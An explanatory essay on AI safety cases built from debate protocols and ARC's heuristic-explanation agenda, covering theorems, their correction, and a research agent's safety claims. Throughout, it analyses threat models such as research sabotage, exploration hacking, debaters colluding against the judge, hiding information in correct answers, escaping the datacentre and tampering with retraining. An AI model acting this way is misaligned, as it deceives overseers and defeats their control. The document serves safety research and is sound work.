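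The stakes in the four rounds are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and Alice gains what Bob loses. Suppose Alice is honest and Bob opens with a wrong estimate. He can stay wrong until the human judgement in the last round exposes his error, or he can switch to the truth earlier, in which case Alice gains from the inconsistency. Because the stakes grow, her gain at that point exceeds her earlier losses.

### What the theorem guarantees

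The theorem has two main hypotheses and a condition on training. Let A be the set of strategies available to the prover. A-provability means that a single strategy in A correctly answers the question and every subclaim in the decomposition, so the model must be able to solve everything it might have to argue about.

Stability limits how fast errors can grow on the way up the tree. A decomposition is ρ-stable at a claim if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ. If a claim holds when at least two of its three subclaims do, ρ is 2. In the worst case one subclaim is already false, so an error in either of the others flips the result. If all three subclaims must be true, ρ is 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. Overturning a quarter of the favourable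 studies removes the majority, so ρ is 4.

The condition on training concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. In an α-approximate equilibrium, neither player could gain more than α by changing strategy. Alice has to be the leader because the proof constructs a good Bob for each fixed Alice. For real training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

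Write L(x) for the correct answer to a question x, A(x) for Alice's answer, and d for the number of levels. Take a small number ε and let s = ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. Theorem 6.2, in the July 2026 version that corrects an error in the first, assumes that A-provability and ρ-stability each hold with probability at least 1 − s over the questions, and that α < s. Then in every α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader,

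P[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 − 5ε.

With a width of 3 (three subclaims per claim), a depth d of 3, ρ = 2 and ε = 0.01, Alice is right on more than 95% of questions. But s is then 0.01/16 = 0.000625, so provability and stability must each hold on at least 99.9375% of the questions. A model that could answer all the subclaims on only 99% of questions would not qualify. Training must also come within 0.000625 of equilibrium payoff.

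These conditions are so strict because an honest Alice's average payoff is only 1/16, which is 100 times s, while the stake in the last round is 1. The proof deducts 2s for the questions where provability or stability fails, so her honest payoff is at least 98s. If she is wrong on 5% of questions, a good Bob can limit her payoff to 95s plus a margin of s. The Bob she actually faces does less than s worse than that, so her payoff is below 97s. She could therefore gain more than s by becoming honest, which cannot happen in an approximate equilibrium.

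Each extra level makes the requirements stricter by a factor of ρ. At depth 10, provability and stability must each fail on fewer than five questions in a million. The example above has only 27 claims at the bottom of its tree, so a human could judge all of them without a debate. Debate becomes worthwhile on larger trees, provided ρ is much smaller than the width.

Bob may need a lot of computation too. The theorem lets him use a circuit (a network of elementary operations) whose size grows as q·8^q·n·d²/s², where q is the width and n is the length of the question, and any of its components may call Alice. In the example this comes to about 35 billion times n, before a constant factor that the proof doesn't specify. This is an upper bound, and a real Bob may need far less. But the factor 8^q makes the bound very large for wide trees. Comparing 30 studies of a drug at one level would bring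 in a factor of about 10²⁷. Grouping the studies would reduce the width but add levels.

One check requires neither provability nor stability. Theorem 6.1, from which the equilibrium result follows, limits a dishonest Alice's payoff against a good Bob, whatever kind of argument she uses. If Alice averages 0.06 against a Bob who is within 0.000625 of his best response, she must be right on at least 94% of questions. Developers can measure her payoff, but they still have to show that Bob is that good, because a dishonest Alice could earn just as much against a weak Bob.

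The theorem also defines the "correct" answer, L(x), as the one that follows from an argument whose basic facts humans would accept. If people systematically misjudge some of those facts, L(x) is the mistaken answer, and a perfectly trained Alice will give it.

### The research agent and its safety claim

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) set out the upper part of the trace in May 2025. The debate protocol was published the following month in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025).

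The agent in the sketch does AI research inside an AI company. Its developers send a question to a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works there for a fixed period, say 12 hours, on something that would take a person one or two weeks, and returns a document like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They don't ask it questions that involve value judgements. A second copy, which can't run code, answers researchers' questions directly, and Buhl and colleagues leave it to a separate argument.

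The safety claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes. The main worry is sabotage of research, for example through faked data. Four key claims support it (the labels are from the sketch):

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game (C2.1).
- In any such equilibrium, the agent makes few errors (C2.2).
- The error rate does not grow in deployment (C2.3).
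- The setting can tolerate that many errors (C1.2).

Theorem 6.2 belongs mostly to the second claim. The others concern the training run, the deployment and the datacentre.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

C2.1 requires that an efficient pair of models exists at equilibrium (C3.1), that training converges (C3.2), and that it converges to the right point (C3.3).

A proof should establish the first of these, and Buhl and colleagues list that proof as item E4.1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since supplied it for an estimator whose size is bounded relative to the prover's. But the proof doesn't provide a way to build the estimator, because it uses gradient descent toward the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems written about the 2025 version, suggests that an exponential-time algorithm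 is probably unavoidable here unless someone finds further natural assumptions.

If returns from training flattened and the outputs looked roughly reasonable when checked, that would be evidence that training has settled (E4.2). This didn't happen in what *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes as the only end-to-end attempt so far. Guan and Hou trained a prover and an estimator, both starting from a language model with one billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

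Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and how gradient-based training works. Their experiment can't establish that. The prover hardly changed from its starting model, so the run is weak evidence about where successful training would lead. They also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities instead of to win the game, and they list small models and shallow trees among their limitations. Still, the result counts against assuming that training will reach the equilibrium because the equilibrium is attractive.

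Three further claims have to connect the point where training settles with the global equilibrium. One is that training could find that equilibrium in reasonable time (C4.1). Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence for this (E5.1). A computer can quickly solve such leader-follower games if they are small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. A model may also have learned something from long experience that takes a very large tree of arguments to spell out.

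The next claim is that exploration hacking is the main way training could end up elsewhere (C4.2). In his talk, Pfau treated convergence as essentially a matter of blocking exploration hacking. In the sketch, he and his co-authors call the claim "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box, E5.2, blank. Ordinary training might instead get stuck at a poor local solution. A model might also manipulate its training using knowledge of how the loss behaves, but they assume this one isn't capable enough.

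The last is that no exploration hacking occurred (C4.3). In debate, exploration hacking would mean never raising a kind of objection that training would reward. Both debaters could do this together and deceive the judge. The sketch requires "exploration guarantees" against this (E5.3), meaning evidence that the models are not passing up much reward. Nobody knows how to provide them. One idea is to sample a trusted model many times and use its best attempts to estimate what further exploration would earn. Another is to freeze Alice, train Bob further and see whether her reward falls. If it barely falls, there was probably little left for Bob to find, unless he is holding back too.

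A commenter on the forum version, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, objected that this puts most of the alignment problem into one part of the safety case. Suppose the models know a password that humans could check but that trial and error would never find. Making sure they reveal it means getting them to volunteer anything they know that humans can verify, which the commenter thought was nearly as hard as aligning them.

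The theorem requires somewhat less than this. In the worked example, a debater may withhold anything that would raise its average payoff by less than 0.000625, because the 5ε already allows for it. But the developers would have to quantify the value of strategies nobody has seen. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, in which case the flattening in E4.2 might never clearly appear.

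### From winning debates to true answers

C2.2 compares the agent with an imaginary process that Buhl and colleagues call M. M constructs every possible argument and counterargument, follows every branch to the end and asks a simulated human to judge each one. Running M would take far too much computation. A debate follows one branch and relies on the players having anticipated the rest, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were good.

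So the agent's answers have to match those of a slightly perturbed M (C3.4), and slightly perturbed versions of M have to be right on most tasks (C3.5). A proof should establish the match (E4.3), and Theorem 6.2 now does so if its hypotheses hold. One hypothesis is provability, which Buhl and colleagues don't list among their key assumptions. This is hard to satisfy for open research questions, where a model may well identify a promising experiment without being able to settle every subclaim in the argument for it.

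The other hypothesis, stability (C4.6), also has a blank evidence box (E5.5). UK AISI's list of open problems points out that most real computations contain at least one unstable point. For example, the debaters may have to interpret a question before they collect evidence about it, and a wrong interpretation invalidates the steps that follow, however much evidence there is. The evidence may also be less varied than it looks, since three experiments that use the same faulty dataset can all be wrong for the same reason.

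According to Buhl and colleagues, failures of stability make debate less useful but not less safe, because the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question. The theorem doesn't justify that much reassurance, because Alice always answers yes or no in the protocol. An unstable argument lowers her reward on average, so training should discourage it, but someone could still use her answer to a particular question. UK AISI writes more bluntly in its list that where no perfect answer exists, the debate "could output anything". A deployed agent would need a separate rule for when to withhold an answer.

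M has to be right as well as stable. One doubt is whether arguments split into subclaims lead to the truth at all (C4.4). Theoretical arguments support the claim that they do (E5.4), but a good researcher's taste in problems may not break down into subclaims. A false conclusion might also look valid because the debater uses a term in different senses in different subclaims, as in the earlier mistake about the two banks. A human who sees only one subclaim at the bottom of the tree can't notice this. Some other protocols let debaters cross-examine each other about such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not.

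M also depends on its judges (C4.5). Their random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. Developers could run trial debates in mathematics, where they can check the judges against known answers (E6.1), though good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to research proposals. Irving, who worked on both the theorem and the sketch, distinguishes whether every slightly perturbed M is safe from whether training produces one. He notes that systematic human bias can make the answer to the first question no, regardless of the second. He gives the example of safety research, which many organisations want to automate with such methods, and where people love to be optimistic about new schemes.

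A commenter on the sketch added that debaters might steer judges toward kinds of questions they had never considered. One reply proposed protocols that report uncertainty when the questions differ too much from those that people usually get right. The agent would then answer fewer questions, possibly too few to compete with less careful systems.

The judge in training would usually be a model that imitates humans, so the imitation must be accurate as well (C5.2). This model could collude with the debaters. Tests might show that it isn't capable of such deception (E6.2), since a judge of small subclaims can be much weaker than the debaters. But Buhl and colleagues regard it as an open question whether that argument works for a judge good enough to be useful. Finally, the safety case needs a side-claim that M has no other important problems (C4X.1), supported by a record of red-teaming.

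### Keeping the error rate down

A model could behave honestly until training ends and then stop, or it could meet questions unlike those it was trained on. To support C2.3, Buhl and colleagues propose never ending the training (E3.1). Each action the agent takes is debated, with a question such as "Is this the right next action?", and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. The agent therefore faces the same pressure towards correct answers as before.

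This is a good argument if the retraining is frequent enough and the agent can't interfere with it. It also relies on errors doing little harm, because the agent acts first and training corrects it afterwards. Christiano's notion of a low-stakes setting makes this precise. Let c be the greatest loss a single decision can cause, and m the number of decisions between retrainings. (Buhl and colleagues call these ρ and k, but those letters have other meanings in the theorem.) The stakes are low if cm is small compared with everything at stake.

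With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most of the order of cm√T, so the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. Debate leaves some fraction e of errors in the signal, which adds a term of the order of ceT to the total. If e is 5%, then however long training continues, the bound allows an average loss per decision of the order of a twentieth of the largest loss a single decision can cause.

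### Whether the datacentre can tolerate the errors

C1.2 covers three ways the agent could do harm: false research, malicious code hidden in the output, and escape from the datacentre. Threat modelling with outside experts would support the claim that there are no others (C2X.1). Buhl and colleagues develop the argument only for false research. They assume the agent places each remaining error where it does the most damage. They then argue that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions (C3.6) and that the agent can't take that many in one run (C3.7).

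The second of these is supposed to be a simple calculation (E4.5), but it gives worrying numbers. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in its 12 hours. At the worked example's 5% error rate, 100 of them are bad on average, and the agent could surely fake a result with fewer. An average of one bad action per run requires an error rate of 0.05%. Provability and stability must then each hold on 99.999375% of questions, and the bound on Bob's circuit grows by a factor of 10,000.

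This bound limits only the average error rate, so the errors could be concentrated in a few runs. At a 5% error rate, every action could be bad in one run out of 20. The calculation therefore needs a further assumption about how many errors can occur in the same run.

As another safeguard in the sketch, a separately trained checker debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 5% chance of passing each debate and the debates were independent, it would pass three of them about once in 8,000 attempts. But a paper that exploits a bias in the judges will probably get through the second debate the same way it got through the first. Choices that are each harmless but together steer a line of research are also hard to catch by asking whether the paper is true. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent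 to coordinate such choices between runs.

Buhl, posting as Marie_DB, agreed with a critic that C1.2 is the weakest part of the sketch. She thought the sketch should have given more attention to the possibility that the agent could undermine the set-up by persuading someone to relax it or by tampering with the retraining inside the datacentre. The team had spent less time on this part because it ultimately wants to cover high-stakes settings, where C2.3 and C1.2 both fail as they stand. One idea for those settings is to debate candidate actions before the agent takes any.

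Correct answers may also fall short of what people want from an aligned system. The argument that they are enough is that you can always ask a truthful model what the right thing to do is. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* calls this a motte and bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim but then relies on a much bolder one. The sketch avoids relying on the bolder claim by keeping value judgements out of the agent's work and limiting what the agent can do. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem.

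### The table of steps

The status column records the support that exists now, not the evidence that Buhl and colleagues hope for. The kinds are the ones in the earlier checklist, and the two unlabeled rows come from the theorem. Someone else could reasonably divide the steps differently.

| Label | Step | Kind | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3.1 | An efficient pair of models at equilibrium exists | Proof | E4.1: proof | Proved |
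| – | Bob can afford the extra computation | Bounds | None | Open |
| C3.2 | Training settles into a local equilibrium | Training | E4.2: flattening returns, plausible outputs | Open |
| C4.1 | Training can find the global equilibrium in reasonable time | Training | E5.1: results on much simpler games | Argued |
| C4.2 | Exploration hacking is the main obstacle | Training | E5.2: left blank | Open |
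| C4.3 | The models did not hack exploration | Training | E5.3: exploration guarantees, missing | Open |
| C3.4 | At equilibrium, answers match a slightly perturbed M | Proof | E4.3: proof, given provability and stability | Proved |
| – | The model can answer every subclaim (provability) | Hypotheses | None | Open |
| C4.6 | Small perturbations do not change M's answer (stability) | Hypotheses | E5.5: left blank | Open |
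| C4.4 | Arguments split into subclaims lead to the truth | Terms | E5.4: theoretical arguments | Argued |
| C5.1 | Human judges have little systematic error | Terms | E6.1: trial debates, still to run | Argued |
| C5.2 | The simulated judge imitates them accurately | Terms | E6.2: capability tests, still to run | Argued |
| C4X.1 | M has no other important problem | Terms | E4X.1: red-teaming, still to do | Open |
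| C2.3 | The error rate does not grow in deployment | Lasting | E3.1: continued training | Argued |
| C2X.1 | The three threats are the only ones | Enough | E2X.1: threat modelling | Argued |
| C3.6 | Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Enough | E4.4: threat modelling | Argued |
| C3.7 | The agent cannot take Z bad actions in one run | Bounds | E4.5: calculation, given the spread of errors | Argued |
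| C2.5 | The agent cannot smuggle out malicious code | Enough | Not developed | Open |
| C2.6 | The agent cannot escape | Enough | Not developed | Open |
| C0.1 | The copy that answers questions is safe | Enough | Separate argument, not developed | Open |
| C0X.1 | Using both copies together adds no risk | Enough | Not developed | Open |

No row has the status "measured", whereas the developers' own documents rest almost entirely on measurements. Some experiments have found that debate helps judges who have less information than the debaters. But according to Buhl and colleagues, this hasn't so far carried over to cases where the debaters have little or no information advantage, and a superhuman agent's advantage would lie mostly in its ability.

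Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They wrote this before the corrected theorem existed, but the theorem supplies only the two proofs they were already counting on. They suggest combining the argument with independent ones, based on tests of the agent's behaviour or on an understanding of its internals, so that the overall safety case might be decent even if each argument has flaws.

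## What corrections and stronger theorems did to the debate trace

Both rows marked "proved" in the debate trace rest on a theorem whose first version was wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published that version in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Anyone who marked those rows "proved" during those thirteen months was mistaken, because there was no valid proof. The corrected paper credits Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who have since joined as co-authors, with finding and fixing the error.

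### The error in the first version

The mistake was in the definition of stability, the condition that small errors in the subclaims cannot easily overturn the conclusion. The 2025 version used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given how the earlier subclaims turned out. It should have used marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that each subclaim is true taken by itself.

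The rules of the 2025 debate used conditional probabilities too, and the example with primes shows what goes wrong. Bob again gives each of the three ranges one chance in three of containing a factor of x. A random draw then decides, one range at a time, whether each contains the factor, and Bob must update after each result. By the third range, he must say that it certainly contains the factor if the first two came up empty, and that it certainly doesn't if the draw has already put the factor in one of them.

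Alice only has to challenge Bob's number for the third range, because the true chance is still one in three. A third of the time Bob says "certainly", and she gains 2/3 of the stake. The rest of the time he says "certainly not", and she gains 1/3. On average she earns 4/9 of the stake by defending a false claim, without knowing anything about the factors of x. Bob could avoid this by treating the ranges as independent, but his numbers would then imply a 30% chance that x is prime, which contradicts his opening estimate, and Alice would profit from that contradiction instead.

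If Bob's number is a marginal probability, it stays at one in three however the draw turns out, and Alice has nothing to exploit. But an honest Alice can then hold Bob only to his marginal probabilities, so stability has to limit the damage he can do while keeping each of them nearly right, which is a harder condition to meet. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. The claim loses its majority only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong however the others turned out, the probability of 17 errors is less than one in a billion billion. If the 1% is only a marginal probability, the errors can coincide. In the worst case, there is a 3.9% chance that 17 randomly chosen supporting papers are all wrong together, which still leaves each paper with a 1% chance of error. The claim then fails 3.9% of the time, so ρ, the factor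 by which errors grow from one level to the next, is about 3.9.

The 2025 theorem assumed a ρ of 1/2, so that errors halved at each level on the way up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had argued that majority votes over enough independent evidence would achieve this. Under the marginal definition, ρ can't be below 1 if the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all, because the errors that overturn it can all happen together. The bound on Bob's computation also got worse, as its dependence on the width q (the number of subclaims per claim) went from 4^q to 8^q. This is an increase by a factor of 8 for three subclaims and about a billion for 30.

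"The proof is correct" was the first entry in the checklist of bridging assumptions, and it is easy to take for granted. This paper did have careful readers, and the 2025 version acknowledges detailed comments from several people. It also credits Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, with rejecting Irving's incomplete understandings of earlier versions. Insisting on a complete formal proof would have exposed the mistake, because the theorem was false and no such proof could exist. Without a formal proof, a "proved" label should at least give the version of the paper and the names of those who checked it.

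The correction also changed the meaning of row C4.6, which nobody had marked as proved. The row asserts that small perturbations don't change the answer, and its wording can stay as it is. But a developer who had tested it by adding independent errors to the subclaims would have measured the wrong quantity and would have to repeat the test with errors that coincide.

### A protocol that samples the subclaims

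Three months after the correction, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a different protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced Bob's estimates with random checks. A round goes like this:

1. Alice splits her current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Her answers must imply the claim under a combining rule, such as a majority vote, that everybody accepted beforehand.
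2. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if the human agrees with her.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her. If there is no majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support her, so checking one of the 66 at random exposes a false answer with probability at least 17/66, just over a quarter. If she says that exactly 50 papers support her, she needs only one false answer to lie about the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it drops to 1 in 50. He would reject that argument in step 2 as too sensitive.

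The measure he uses is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive set must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers gives a sum of 66/17, or about 3.9. If a claim needs all q of its subclaims to be true, each subclaim is a sensitive set by itself, so every weight is 1 and the sensitivity is q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in their corrected paper that fractional block sensitivity equals ρ in the marginal definition of stability, so both protocols suit the same problems.

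The proof that Bob catches false claims is short. Suppose Alice is defending a false claim. Her answers to the subclaims imply it, so some of them are wrong, and correcting all the wrong ones would reverse the conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive set, and their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, and Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. So he lands on a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false claim in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds,

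P[Alice loses] ≥ ρ⁻ᵈ.

Bob never needs to know which answer is wrong, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw where neither of them can find it.

With ρ = 2 and d = 3, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/8. Each debate uses fresh random choices, so the chance that 35 debates all miss the false claim is at most (7/8)³⁵, just under 1%. As with the July protocol, this saves work when the tree is wide. With 99 subclaims per claim, a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, the tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom, but 293 debates are enough to bring the chance of missing a false claim below 1%.

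### Which assumptions the new protocol changes

The July theorem guarantees correct answers only on average, and only at a Stackelberg equilibrium. The October theorem holds for each question separately, and Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. They expect this to make training much more stable but report no training runs.

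The more useful change for a safety case may be that Bob's part is a fixed calculation. A short program could do it, and such a program can't collude with Alice or hold back objections during training. The calculation takes little computation for a majority vote. For an arbitrary combining rule, the number of sets to check could double with every extra subclaim, so the trace still needs a line about computation if claims have many subclaims.

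Training also has more room for error. If Alice can defend all her true answers, she wins every debate by being honest. If she is wrong on a fraction w of questions, she loses at least w/8 of her debates in the example with ρ = 2 and d = 3. Suppose training brings her win rate within α of the best possible, and provability or stability fails on a fraction s of questions. Then w is at most 8(α + s), so guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% requires α + s to be at most 0.00625. The July theorem needed 0.000625 for each condition, though the two games score payoffs differently.

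Developers could also run the debates on each answer before anyone relies on it. The bound on catching a false claim holds for any strategy Alice might have, including one she reached by exploration hacking. Training failures would then leave developers with fewer useful answers, without making false ones much more likely to get through.

| Step in the trace | With the July theorem | With October debates on every answer |
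|---|---|---|
| Bob can afford the extra computation | Open | Settled for simple combining rules |
| Training reaches the right equilibrium (C3.2, C3.3) | Needed for true answers | Needed only for useful ones |
| The models did not hack exploration (C4.3) | Needed for true answers | Needed only for useful ones |
| Small perturbations do not change the answer (C4.6) | Assumed for most questions | Bob checks it in every round |
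| The model can answer every subclaim (provability) | Assumed for most questions | Alice may lose where it fails |
| Arguments split into subclaims lead to the truth (C4.4) | Needed | Needed |
| Judges are accurate, and so is the model of them (C5.1, C5.2) | Needed | Needed |

The October protocol also supplies the missing rule for withholding an answer, since a user can discard any answer that loses a debate. This helps with the calculation in C3.7, where an average error rate allowed the errors to be concentrated in a few runs. If 35 debates precede each action, the probability that a false action gets through is below 1%, however many others the agent has tried. If the developers also stop the run at the first loss, the probability that two false actions get through is less than 1 in 10,000.

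Stopping at the first loss could end an honest agent's run early, though, because the agent loses whenever it takes a correct action that it can't defend subclaim by subclaim. If that happened on one action in 1,000, a run of 2,000 actions would end early 86% of the time. Discarding the action and continuing is more practical, but an agent that kept trying false actions could then get about 19 of them through in a run. Doubling the number of debates to 70 reduces the average to about 0.2.

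At 35 debates for each of 2,000 actions, the judge has to settle 70,000 claims in the agent's 12 hours, or 97 a minute. A human team is unlikely to manage that, so the safety case would depend even more heavily on a model that imitates human judges. If the judge has a bias that favours a false subclaim, that bias will be present in all 35 debates, just as it would be in the sketch's repeated checks of a finished paper.

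### What no debate protocol of this kind can avoid

Li and colleagues prove that a better set of rules could not reduce the number of human judgements by much. They consider a checker that sees Alice's whole tree, has an honest Bob to help, can exchange any messages with Alice, and asks the human m questions. They assume that the sensitivity is at least ρ everywhere in the tree and that no question appears twice at the bottom. For any such checker, they find a second set of possible human answers that reverses the top claim. The probability that at least one of the checker's m questions has a different answer in the two sets is at most m/ρᵈ. If none does, the checker sees the same answers in both cases and gives the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them.

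A checker that is right 99% of the time in both cases therefore needs at least 0.98ρᵈ questions. For the tree with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, the minimum is 63, compared with 293 for the new protocol. At ten levels it is about a million. Cleverer debate rules can't remove the stability row for arguments of this shape, so it makes more sense for a tracer to look for less sensitive ways of splitting the same question.

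The result assumes, as does all earlier theory of debate, that human judgement is a black box that can be queried but not inspected. In other areas of complexity theory, protocols became much stronger once they could use the structure of the computation being checked. Li and colleagues think it implausible that a protocol could do this with human judgement, since that would be like reading its code, but they leave open that a weaker departure from the black box might help. They also allow Alice to use any strategy, so a protocol that exploited the computational limits of a real model might do better.

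### Correct answers that carry something else

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even if all of this works and the agent's answers are true, a correct verdict does not determine which arguments the debater used to reach it. For example, a debater who has to establish that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, even though nobody asked about it, without any statement in the debate being false.

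In their simplest illustration, a machine has to find any one of several marked entries in a long list. It looks in one half of the list slightly more often if a secret bit is 0, and in the other half if the bit is 1. Every answer it returns is correct, but someone who sees the answers can guess the bit better than chance.

Holland and colleagues analysed this for the older debate protocol, in which the debaters write out the whole argument. They proved that a debater can hide information by shifting its statements by amounts too small to affect its chance of winning, and that this information adds up over many rounds. Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge a drift that persists over many statements, but it gives the judge more work and covers only the strategy they studied. They didn't examine the newer protocols. Still, the October theorem limits only false answers, and an honest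 Alice can split a claim in any way that passes Bob's test.

A trace for the research agent should therefore have a row, with kind "enough" and status open, stating that no choice among correct answers does serious harm. If that claim is false, the step from honesty to alignment can fail even when every answer is correct. Resetting the datacentre after each run doesn't close the channel completely, because the finished paper leaves the datacentre and may return as background reading for the next question.

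### Learning what the judge will accept

Most theory of debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Their debaters face a sequence of questions. For each one, a proposer gives an answer, a responder argues against it, and the judge delivers a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. They know the set of judges they might face, but not which one they have. The measure of success is how few wrong answers the proposer gives over the sequence.

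In this setting, Lechner and colleagues construct problems that adversarial debaters can't learn at all, although cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. When the debaters cooperate, the responder raises its objections in good faith, and both sides use the verdict to work out which judge they have. This counts against C4.1, the claim that training can find the global equilibrium in reasonable time, because debaters may be unable to discover a winning strategy even when one exists. The October theorem doesn't address this problem, since an Alice who hasn't learned the true answers can't play the honest strategy. A safety case can't easily switch to cooperation, because that assumes both debaters want to find the truth, and developers use debate because they can't count on that.

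The other result is that debate can be much more fragile than ordinary online learning when the judge makes mistakes. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true answer after each guess, and if a small share of those answers is corrupted, its error rate settles near the rate of corruption. In debate, for every constant c above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most c mistakes with a perfect judge, but k misjudged rounds force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to ck. If c is 10 and the judge errs in 100 of 10,000 rounds, the learner makes on the order of 1,000 mistakes, so a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the debaters wrong about 10% of the time.

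Lechner and colleagues built these problems to be hard, and the judge's errors can fall wherever they do the most damage. Random errors may well do less damage, as the sketch assumes in treating them as averaging out over training. But the sketch gives no figure for how accurate a judge has to be, and this result makes it risky to assume that 99% is enough. Developers could test whether it is in the mathematics debates that the sketch already proposes, by reversing a known share of the judge's verdicts during training and counting how many extra wrong answers the trained model gives.

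## A trace that starts from a conjecture about explaining neural networks

Suppose an AI assistant answers a billion questions a day, and its developers want to claim that the chance of it causing a catastrophe in its first year is below 1 in 1,000. The probability per answer then has to average less than about 3 in a million billion. Testing can't establish this, because to be 95% confident, the developers would have to run about 3,000 years' worth of questions without a catastrophe.

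The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical group whose agenda goes back to Paul Christiano, hopes to compute such probabilities from a network's weights instead. The debate trace had a theorem at the bottom, but this plan has a conjecture. One of the group's researchers describes the plan, speaking only for himself, in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*:

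1. Watch the model's training and record structure as the weights acquire it.
2. Turn the record into advice for an estimator, an algorithm that works out from the weights how the model behaves on average.
3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs the model will meet, and compute the probability of catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

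The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers proofs about large networks unworkable. Its paper *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof has to allow for the worst case for every interaction inside the network, including those incidental to the behaviour in question. As these allowances accumulate, the bound that the proof establishes gets looser.

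A heuristic explanation is instead a best guess made by assuming that there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. A digit is 4.5 on average, so the first guess for the twenty digits is 90. Learning that the first digit is 5 raises the guess to 90.5, and learning that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation is always open to defeaters, meaning new information that would change its estimate.

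Surprise accounting measures the quality of such an explanation in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The total is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains once you accept it. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that returns TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
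| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which returns TRUE three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With the last pattern, one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other, and "A or not A" is always true. That explanation is a proof, but ARC doesn't require explanations to be proofs. The numbers depend on what we assume would have been normal. Counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that it was equally likely to be an AND gate, and ARC hasn't found a way to avoid such choices.

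For a neural network, the hope is to search automatically for the explanation with the least total surprise. That explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network, because only the estimator has to use it.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

All this is pointless if the explanations don't exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two different inputs to the same output.

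Let C be a reversible circuit that takes in 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) that takes a circuit C and a string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C with V(C, π) = 1;
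- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

V checks explanations. Every circuit with the surprising property has a fairly short explanation that V accepts, and hardly any random circuit has one.

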